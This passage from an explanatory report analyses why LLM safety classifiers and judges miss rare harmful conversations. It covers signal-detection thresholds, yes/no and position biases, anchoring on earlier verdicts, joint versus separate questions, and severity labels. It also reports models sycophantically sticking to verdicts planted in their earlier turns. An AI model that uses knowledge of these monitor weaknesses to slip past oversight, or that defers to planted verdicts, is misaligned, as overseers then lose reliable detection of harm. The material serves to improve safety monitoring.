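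| Experts' label | Papers | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | 645 | 46.2% | 10.1% | 4.2% |
| Technical advance | 109 | 35.8% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Interesting hypothesis | 62 | 59.7% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| All | 816 | 45.8% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

Larger models were much more reliable overall. The rarest type had the highest number of unreliable scores at every model size, but the second rarest had the fewest, so rarity alone can't explain the differences. Some types may be harder to recognize.

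A forced choice can hide a model's uncertainty. Experts labeled one paper, about how Oregon set its health care priorities, an interesting hypothesis. The smallest model gave that label 32.6% and the other two labels 33.7% each, for an R-score of 0.00. If forced to choose, it would have given a wrong label, and the answer would not have shown that the three were nearly tied.

Li's experiment measures how well a model separates the labels. It does not test whether separate queries find more of the rare papers than a single multiple-choice question, and that matters most for finding rare harm.

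The R-score also needs changes before it suits safety work, because it assumes that exactly one label is right. In the earlier example, a user mentions a plan for suicide while asking for help with a spreadsheet. If the model gives 95% to "ordinary task", 95% to "suicide risk" and 2% to a third label, both high answers are correct. But the division reduces them to about 49% each, and the resulting R-score of 0.35 counts as unreliable. A safety pipeline should keep the original probabilities and allow several labels at once, so that it records both the task and the risk.

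The probabilities may also be less informative than they look. Kang examined how a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between two answers. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer, and changing which symbols stood for yes and no altered some of the results. A model like this could get a high R-score even when its answers are wrong.

### Shuffled options and reversed questions

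A team that can't run a query for every label can use checks that need fewer queries. *Option randomization* repeats the multiple-choice question with the labels in a different order, so "New finding" might be option A one time and option C the next. A related check reorders the options but keeps each one's letter the same, which helps to distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. A *reversed question* asks what the main contribution is *not*. If the model first answered "New finding", it should now choose the option that contains the other two types.

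Li counted how often each check changed the model's label. The smallest model's labels changed 10.5% to 25.4% of the time, depending on the check, and the largest model's changed just over 5% of the time on average. "Interesting hypothesis" labels generally changed most often. Reversed questions gave the strongest signal, though some of those changes may come from the awkward wording rather than from uncertainty about the paper.

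These changes can affect research results. Li used the labels to estimate whether technical advances get fewer citations than new findings. In 8 of 15 comparisons, a check changed the statistical significance of the estimate.

An answer can stay the same in every order and still be wrong. Among the "interesting hypothesis" papers, the labels that changed were often more accurate than those that didn't. A model strongly biased toward the most common label will choose it in any order. Shuffling can therefore identify a safety classifier's unstable judgments, but it won't catch a harmful conversation that the model confidently labels ordinary every time.

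Each of these checks takes one extra call per item, however many labels there are. That saves few calls over separate queries when there are only three labels, but with 25, two shuffles take far fewer calls than a query for each label.

### What separate questions cost

Asking 25 questions separately about a million conversations takes 25 million calls. Putting the conversation first and the question last in each prompt avoids part of the cost, because the system can process the conversation once and reuse that computation for every question. Asking separately still goes against the usual advice on saving money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) blames the waste on classifying one text at a time. It also tests prompts that ask for several labels at once, where one answer can affect another.

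False alarms also add up across questions. Suppose each of the 25 questions wrongly flags 0.1% of benign conversations, the errors are independent, and a single "yes" is enough to label a conversation harmful. The pipeline would then flag about 2.5% of benign conversations, or nearly 25,000 out of a million, to find at most 100 harmful ones. A team that asks every question separately therefore still needs a good rule for combining the answers.

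Separate questions also lose context that can be useful. If one stage finds that a violent passage belongs to a novel, the next stage should probably have that information. A judge that sees only one label also can't compare it with a better one, and may say yes to anything that roughly fits. This could help explain a result in *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), where language models sorted students' questions into 12 categories. Performance dropped sharply when the models made a separate yes-or-no judgment for each category, which the researchers had expected to be easier. For most rare categories, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was below 0.20.

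That result is a serious problem for the idea that separate questions will find more rare cases. One possible compromise is to ask the questions separately and then show a second judge the conversation and all the answers. The second judge could use one answer to interpret another, and could look again where they conflict, such as when one answer says that a conversation never mentions weapons and another says that the user wants help building one.

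## The case for graded scores instead of a forced yes or no

A series of 25 "no" answers does not show which were close calls. According to the third view, pipelines lose the most on close calls, often at a threshold that nobody chose on purpose. Its remedy is for each stage to report a graded score and for the team to set the threshold deliberately. The underlying theory dates from the 1950s, when engineers were studying how to detect signals in noisy communication channels.

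### Two bell curves and a threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with a person on a street on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. The listener combines the sound, a vague outline and a trace of perfume into a single amount of evidence that someone is coming. There is usually more evidence when someone is there, but the amount varies enough that an empty street sometimes produces more than an occupied one, and the listener still has to decide whether someone is coming.

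Suppose a safety judge gives every conversation a suspicion score. The scores of benign conversations form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful conversations form a bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value, $d'$ ("d prime"). The distance between the two centres is therefore $d'$, and it measures how well the judge can tell the two kinds apart. If $d'$ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores are useless. If $d'$ is 2, the curves overlap, but a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random benign one 92% of the time.

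The decision threshold $c$ is a point on the same scale, and the judge flags everything above it. Recall $R$ is the share of the harmful curve above $c$, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of the benign curve above $c$:

$$R = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-c),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Moving $c$ changes both rates in the same direction, so only a larger $d'$ can give higher recall without more false alarms.

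The calculation also works in reverse, from hit and false alarm rates to $d'$. In one of Landy's examples, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one. That is a hit rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 35%, which give a $d'$ of about 1.17. Recall alone is not enough to calculate $d'$, because an observer who says "yes" on every trial has perfect recall and a $d'$ of 0.

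### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a harmful conversation and $C_{\text{fa}}$ the cost of flagging a benign one. For a conversation with score $x$, flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x)\, C_{\text{miss}} > P(\text{benign} \mid x)\, C_{\text{fa}}.$$

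If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the judge should flag anything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%.

By Bayes' rule, the two probabilities are proportional to $p$ times the height of the harmful curve at $x$, and $1-p$ times the height of the benign curve. The harmful curve's height divided by the benign curve's is $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. Substituting this and solving for $x$ gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

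$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left[\frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}}}{p\,C_{\text{miss}}}\right].$$

The term $d'/2$ is the midpoint between the curves. The rest of the formula raises the threshold when harm is rare and lowers it when misses are serious. The table shows the results for a judge with a $d'$ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
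|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5.6 | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The judge is equally good at telling conversations apart in every row. With equal costs, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% cuts its recall from 84% to 10%, because at 1% most conversations with a fairly high score are still benign. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two considerations cancel out and recall returns to 84%. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners: bombs are very rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one. (In experiments, people tend to move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.)

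Among the million conversations of the earlier example, restoring recall this way would find 84 harmful conversations but raise nearly 160,000 false alarms, as the bottom row shows. A judge with a $d'$ of 4 would find 80 harmful conversations with about 800 false alarms, using the best threshold when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The exact numbers may be unreliable because they depend on the far tails of the curves, where real scores may not follow a bell curve.

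A team can also work backward from a pipeline's error rates to how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify them. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the gate in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, has the best threshold if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This is reasonable for a gate, because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. The second stage's 80% recall and 0.1% false positive rate imply that a miss is only about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. A team might not want to defend that ratio for conversations about suicide, but if the judge answers only yes or no, the team may never find out that it has chosen that ratio.

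### Adding up weak signs

A yes-or-no answer also discards evidence that would be useful in combination. Suppose a conversation shows three mild signs of harm, each 20 times as common in harmful conversations as in benign ones. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999. A single sign raises the probability to about 0.2%, so a judge that considers each sign separately has good reason to answer "no" three times. But if the signs occur independently, together they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, which raises the probability of harm to about 44%.

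In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds after all signs}) = \ln(\text{odds before}) + \sum_k \ln(L_k),$$

where $L_k$ is how many times more common sign $k$ is among harmful conversations. A pipeline can add up such scores as it goes along. Anthropic's production system does something like this when it averages the probe's score with the classifier's.

Real signs are seldom independent. Someone who sounds hopeless is also more likely to sound lonely, so three signs of distress are weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. A team with labelled examples can correct for this by giving overlapping signs less weight, but not if it stored only a "no" for each of the three signs.

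### Rewriting the prompt

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* suggests that rewriting a classifier's prompt to reduce misses may mostly move its threshold. The researchers gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Some prompts put refusing first, some put answering first, and others stressed things like asking for clarification. The researchers counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, then calculated $d'$ and the threshold.

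Prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in thresholds not explained by other factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first than under those that put answering first, with average thresholds of 0.30 and 0.55 respectively, measured from the midpoint between the curves. At a $d'$ of 2.4, which is about average, a model with the lower threshold refuses 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%.

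Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The average threshold fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones, and to 0.36 when the prompt also gave a rule for doubtful cases. The average $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

Refusing a request differs from labelling a conversation, because a model may recognize a harmful request and help anyway. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, compared with 850 for the other ten. Still, anyone who rewrites a classifier's prompt and sees recall go up should check whether false alarms went up too.

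Training data can also move the threshold. The Qwen team at Alibaba started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples when training its safety classifier. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), doubling the proportion of safe examples made the classifier label some borderline cases safe instead of unsafe.

### What the yes-or-no format does to answers

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is called *acquiescence bias*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, using nine tasks on legal documents in English, German and Polish. One version of each task offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and another asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clause is valid.

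In English, the yes-or-no version made all five models give the negative answer more often. GPT-4o's share of negative answers rose from 37% to 63%. Every model gave more correct negatives but also missed more positives, with misses rising by 12% to 330%. A higher threshold for "yes" would have the same effect. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The yes-or-no format seems to have made the models in Braun's study less likely to accept a statement, whether they were asked if they agreed or disagreed with it. When asked in English whether it disagreed, GPT-4o accepted the statement by answering "no" 1,476 times. When it had two labels to choose from, it chose the equivalent label 2,129 times. It also accepted the statement less often when asked whether it agreed, and the other four models showed the same pattern in both wordings. Braun instead concludes that the models favor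 the word "no" whatever it means, because they also gave many "no" answers when asked whether they disagreed. If a safety classifier asks whether a conversation shows signs of harm, either explanation would lead to more misses.

A forced "no" is hard to interpret partly because the model may favour the verdict, the word "no" or the last option printed, which is often "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects using 1.35 million answers about moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action or opposed it, printed "yes" first or "no" first, and in some versions replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. Changing the printed order reverses the effect of a preference for the last option, while using neutral labels removes the effect of a preference for the word "no". Any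 preference for affirming or denying that remains after balancing the labels and their order must concern the verdict itself.

On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option, with almost no preference between the verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased in a simple comparison of the "approve" and "oppose" questions, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. If similar biases appeared in a safety classifier where "yes" means harmful, Sonnet's would cause misses and Luna's would cause false alarms, so no single correction would suit both. Letting the models reason first reduced some of these biases but not others. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested.

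The wording mattered most when a model was close to undecided. Huang estimated each model's position on a dilemma, $\theta$, from separate rating questions, and then fitted its yes-or-no answers with

$$P(\text{endorse}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $m$ is the shift that the wording causes and $s$ is the width of the range over which the model switches answers. If $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1, the wording moves the chance of endorsement from 12% to 88% for a dilemma with $\theta = 0$. With $\theta = 0.8$, the chance is above 99% under either wording. In effect, the wording moves the threshold, which matters only for cases near the threshold.

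Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, found much the same for the order of two options. They gave five now-old models questions in Italian with one right and one wrong answer, and tried both orders. With a passage that contained the answer, Gemini 1.5 chose correctly 93.0% of the time when the right answer came first and 90.9% when it came second. Without the passage, the figures were 76.5% and 61.2%. The preferred position also depended on the model and the task. When the models judged which of two arguments had changed someone's mind, all five did better if the persuasive one came second. Gemma 3 was right 82% of the time in that order and 30% in the other.

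A blatant request for a bomb recipe should get the same label in almost any format. The format is more likely to determine the label when the signs of harm are faint or ambiguous. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers would cancel out a preference for a position, but not Luna's tendency to affirm.

### Severity levels and a third label

A yes-or-no label also puts a mildly violent remark in the same class as detailed instructions for an attack. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) shows how much variation in severity this can hide. The Microsoft team had people rate 1,250 prompts, and the reply that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave to each, as safe, low, medium or high. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover all four levels, and the team switched off content filters, so the data don't show how common harm is in ordinary use.

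Of the 1,250 replies, 141 contained some harm, but only seven reached the highest severity level. A gate that sends a reply for checking only if people rated the prompt as harmful would miss 32 of the 141, because those replies answered prompts rated safe. With yes-or-no labels, the gate's recall is 77%. Severity levels would also show how harmful the 32 missed replies were.

| Severity of the reply | Replies | Past the gate | Recall |
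|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 66 | 69% |
| Medium | 39 | 36 | 92% |
| High | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| All | 141 | 109 | 77% |

This gate misses mostly mild cases, which many teams would accept, but a gate that missed mostly severe ones could have the same overall recall. The 100% is based on only seven severe replies, so it is weak evidence that this gate is safe.

Some classifiers use a third label for borderline content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", where "controversial" means the harm depends on context or reasonable policies differ. Meta's Llama Guard 4 uses only "safe" and "unsafe" (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026, *SalamahBench*).

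To create the third label, the Qwen team trained some models to be strict and others to be loose, then had both kinds label examples outside their training data. The team labeled an example "controversial" when the strict and loose models disagreed. The label therefore covers content between the strict and loose thresholds. A company can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. The table compares F1 scores on four public collections of prompts.

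| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The people who labelled these collections used different standards for what counts as harmful. Aegis counts many borderline prompts as harmful, while ToxicChat and OpenAI's collection are more permissive. The two-label classifier can apply only one threshold to all of them, and it scores about ten points below the better mode on the permissive collections and five below it on Aegis.

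These gains depend on picking the right mode, which is easy after seeing the scores. A company that knows its own policy can choose in advance, but the wrong mode can score lower than the two-label version, as the loose mode did on Aegis. The third label also helped less with chatbot replies, where the better mode was within about two points of the two-label version on six of seven test sets.

### Someone still has to act

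Graded scores let a safety team set or change its threshold after classification, although a common objection is that somebody must still decide whether to block a reply or alert a reviewer. Landy explains that if people answer on a five-point scale of confidence, an experimenter can apply four different thresholds to the same answers afterwards. A safety team with stored scores can likewise change its threshold without running the classifier again. If its reviewers have time for 200 conversations, they can read the 200 with the highest scores.

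An "unsure" option could send many harmless conversations to human review. In another part of Huang's study, models stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded each decision or noted that there was no clear commitment. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, so dropping the yes-or-no format did not make the answers hard to read. Only 1% to 2% of the answers had no clear commitment, and Huang suggests escalating such cases. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 10,000 to 20,000 cases for people to review, when only 100 are harmful. Ordinary conversations might produce fewer, because the study used moral dilemmas, which are designed to be hard.

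Scores are also of little use if they bunch at the extremes. The width $s$ in Huang's fits ranged from 0.95 down to 0.03, and at 0.03 a model jumps almost directly from near-certain "no" to near-certain "yes". The small Qwen model in Kang's audit behaved similarly. Such a model may give both a harmful and a harmless conversation a score of 0.001, so lowering the threshold cannot separate them. Asking for a rating instead of using the probability of "yes" can help. Ratings are also affected by wording, but in Huang's data answers to equivalent rating questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, while biases in the yes-or-no format reached about 0.9.

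Even well-spread scores can be badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often conversations are harmful. For example, a score of 90% may be accurate on a test set where half the conversations are harmful, in which case the evidence behind it multiplies the odds of harm by nine. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.09%. A team that knows the prevalence can correct the score for this, but it also has to know that the evidence is equally strong in both settings.

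Adjusting a model's settings is not an easy way to fix its calibration. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that common measures of calibration conflate how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones with how readily it expresses confidence. Cacioli tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes only the threshold for expressing confidence. In 168,000 trials with three models, changing the temperature also changed how well the models told right answers from wrong ones.

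A severity scale also doesn't make a judge better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the definitions and examples from Microsoft's public severity scale. It caught 92% of the harm in prompts but only 48% of the harm in replies, counting each of four categories separately. Its false positive rates were similar, at about 4% and 5%, so $d'$ was about 3.1 for prompts and 1.6 for replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful replies, but with many more false alarms. Adding examples from the team's own data to the judge's prompt barely helped. Most of the errors involved educational or explanatory text, or words that only sounded harmful, and a judge needs to understand context better to avoid them.

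A pipeline that adds up scores from every stage has to run every stage unless the remaining scores cannot change the result, so it loses much of the saving from early exits.

Graded scores alone would not catch the 40 conversations in the earlier example that are both harmful and ordinary technical tasks. Each should score close to 100% for "ordinary task", so a first-match list that starts with that question would stop there at almost any threshold.

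## Does question order change what current models answer?

In most experiments, language models change some of their answers when the prompt contains an earlier answer, when it asks other questions at the same time, or when a list appears in a different order. The changes range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. It is much less clear whether the changed answers are worse, and none of these experiments measured whether judges miss more of the rare harmful conversations.

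### How one answer changes the next

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, all in one answer. Its coherence and consistency ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. They attribute the difference to anchoring, but GPT-4 might have given equally similar ratings in separate prompts if it treated a good summary as good in every respect. Moving coherence down the list tested the effect of order more directly, and the effect was smaller. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rank correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was 0.40 when it rated coherence first and 0.37 when it rated coherence last.

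Both models are long out of date. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression affects the scores for separate traits, in twelve models that graded essays. After a statistical adjustment, the correlation between traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. That is about as high as in the human graders most prone to the effect. The paper warns that such figures depend heavily on the method, so they can't show that models have improved since GPT-4.

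Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran a cleaner test on 22 open-weight models. Each conversation asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport. The experimenter then writes "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and asks something else about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions of the conversation differ in a single token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. The *coupling* between the questions is

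$$\kappa = \ln(\text{odds of yes} \mid \text{first answer yes}) - \ln(\text{odds of yes} \mid \text{first answer no}).$$

A positive coupling is carryover, and a negative one is contrast. Both occurred among the 3,600 pairs of questions.

Armstrong also looked for the cause in the models' activations. The difference between activations after "Yes" and after "No" has a component that is shared across topics. Removing this component left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random component usually left most of it. But the component's effect differs between models. In three chat models, a fixed push along this shared direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 14% to 49% of questions. In a fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it did so for 96% of questions, and changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used the earlier answer. A correction that worked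 for one model and prompt could therefore make results worse for another.

Carryover, like wording, matters most for close calls. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 1% chance to only 2.7%.

Question order also affects how models answer opinion questions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) randomized whether questions about nearby or distant affordable housing came first. The order shifted the estimated effect of distance in all four open-weight models, but had no detectable effect in people. The study did not directly compare models with people, so it can't show that the models were more sensitive to order.

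Frontier models also stick to earlier answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In one experiment, they wrote a verdict on a moral question into the model's earlier turn and asked the same question again. They chose verdicts that the model sometimes gave but usually didn't. On average, the models abandoned the planted verdict only 53% as often as when they answered afresh. When the planted verdict came with a rationale, this fell to 37–40%. This result applies most directly to a pipeline that asks a judge to double-check its own verdict in the same chat. A question about a different sign of harm may be less closely linked to the earlier answer.

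### When a judge sees an earlier verdict

Pipelines can also pass a verdict from one model to another. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight models on 20 texts in 192,000 calls. Adding a note with a random failing score from an earlier attempt had the following effects on the new scores and on the share of texts that passed (scored at least 4 out of 5).

| Model | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Change in share that passed (percentage points) |
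|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For the last two models, the changes in pass rate could be due to chance. The two models with the largest drops in score were commercial, so general ability did not prevent the effect.

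The exact earlier score may matter less than the fact that an earlier judge scored the text low. For GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the probability of a score starting with 5 fell from 93% without the note to almost zero with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also gave an attempt number and described the text as a revision. Nothing in the prompt revealed that the earlier score was random, so a careful human grader might also treat a failing score as evidence.

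The experiment most like a safety pipeline used 441 campaign messages that people had labelled compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a false label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly.

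In the earlier example, the gate misses ten harmful conversations. Suppose a second judge rereads everything and would normally catch eight of them. If seeing the gate's "no" halved the judge's corrections, as the old label did for GPT-4.1, the judge would catch four. Showing the judge the gate's "no" could still improve overall accuracy, because that "no" is right 99.999% of the time, but it would mislead the judge about the harmful conversations that the second reading is supposed to find.

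Warning GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier verdicts removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages, but seven of 163 correct answers still switched to the false label. On a task with numerical scores, the warning didn't reduce the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it larger. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is more reliable.

That complicates the compromise in which a second judge sees the conversation and all the separate answers. The judge could give its own verdict before seeing the answers, but Huang and Zhang's results suggest it would then tend to stick to that verdict.

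### Several questions in one prompt

Some teams already ask about one criterion at a time. The evaluation software in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default, and the paper cites the halo effect as a reason to keep that default. Several experiments have compared this approach with asking about all the criteria together.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had four OpenAI models score a description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. They compared scoring each criterion in its own prompt with scoring all ten in one joint prompt, then compared two orders of the criteria within the joint prompt. Each condition had 30 runs. The table shows the average distance, across the ten criteria, that the scores from one condition would have to move to match those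 from the other.

| Model | Separate or together | Two orders, asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The two newer models were much less sensitive to order than the GPT-4o models, but overall no less sensitive to whether the questions were asked together. Even two identical conditions would differ slightly over 30 runs, so the smallest shifts may be noise. All the runs scored the same business, so the experiment shows that the format can matter, but not how much it matters for a typical text.

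Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of criteria changes the scores that six open-weight models give to 96 stories and 400 summaries. They moved each criterion through every position in the prompt and compared its average score in the best and worst positions. The gap averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.8. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score.

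Safety pipelines usually record yes-or-no verdicts, and these change too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had models check medical conversations against lists of up to ten requirements, first one requirement at a time and then all together. For Qwen3-32B, 88.7% of individual verdicts matched, but the whole list matched for only 36% of conversations, because a single changed verdict stops a list from matching. If ten verdicts each had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match only about 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of this, since at least 98% of verdicts matched when the researchers repeated the same evaluation.

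*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared joint and separate calls for twelve judges, on criteria that included safety. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each verdict so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points on average, and by 3.0 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts. So the models' answers depend on what else is in the prompt, but separating the questions did not make these judges more accurate. The earlier experiment on students' questions also found no benefit from separate yes-or-no judgments.

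### The order of scores and options

A scoring prompt usually describes what deserves a 1, then a 2, and so on up to 5. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed or shuffled these descriptions for five models on four collections of text. This changed 19% to 46% of the scores. The average shift, counting unchanged scores as zero, was 0.2 to 0.5 points. GPT-4o changed 19% to 28% of its scores, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 32% to 46%.

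Some of those scores might have changed without any reordering. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same question 100 times and found that its probability of choosing one of the two options ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The range was just as wide with the temperature at zero, where the output should vary least. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) subtracts this background variation. Across 18 model versions and settings, reordering the options changed answers about 8 percentage points more often than repeating the same prompt did.

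The preferred position depends on the model. Xu and colleagues rotated five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 28% of the time and Gemma 3 27B picked the last 31% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

Most of the six models showed the least position bias with three or five levels and more with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma 3 27B favored one position by about 59% to 41%. This is another drawback of forced binary judgments, in addition to the preferences for particular words and verdicts. Averaging over different orders is a remedy that takes fairly little compute. For the models that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave,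 while repeating a single order ten times gave almost none.

### What a loss of 2.2 points can hide

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence that asking questions together does little damage. The study collected 963,151 classifications of 3,962 tweets about content moderation from eight models made by four companies. Experts had labelled the tweets on four questions, including whether a tweet was relevant and what position it took. The models answered either one question per prompt or all four together, sometimes with extra questions about things like sarcasm.

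With up to ten questions in a prompt, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the single-question result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. When Pipal and colleagues padded a four-question prompt with background text to the length of the 25-question one, accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the loss came from the extra questions rather than the extra length.

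These are good results for a researcher who wants to know how common each position is among the tweets. They say much less about rare harm. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F).$$

The study's only yes-or-no question was whether a tweet was relevant, and the answer was yes for 59% of tweets. If a 2.2-point drop in accuracy on that question came entirely from missed positives, recall would have fallen by about 3.7 points. When 1% of items are harmful, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only one point, and at the earlier example's prevalence of 0.01%, by a hundredth of a point.

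Accuracy can rise while a classifier gets worse at finding harm. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful, and reordering the questions cuts recall from 80% to 40% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.4%. Accuracy rises from 98.8% to 99.0%, because there are 99 benign conversations for every harmful one.

Equal accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. *Labels, Sources and Routes* gives an example in which a change in presentation altered 11 answers, compared with four when the original prompt was repeated. Of the 11, five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy stayed the same.

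Some of the tweets' labels were rare. For example, only 35 of the 783 tweets labelled for position were in favor of the law. If a joint prompt missed five more of those 35, recall for that label would drop by 14 points, but overall accuracy would drop by only 0.6. However, 35 tweets are too few to measure such a loss well, and Pipal and colleagues call their estimates for that label unreliable. They also put 25 tweets in every prompt, even when they asked only one question, so their results don't compare joint questions with a fresh prompt for each question about each tweet.

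### An audit of both question orders

Kang's audit, published in July 2026, measures carryover directly by writing each possible first answer into the conversation. For two questions, X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Ask X and record the model's probability for each answer.
2. Make two copies of the conversation, one in which the model has answered yes to X and one in which it has answered no.
3. Ask Y in each copy and record the probabilities again.
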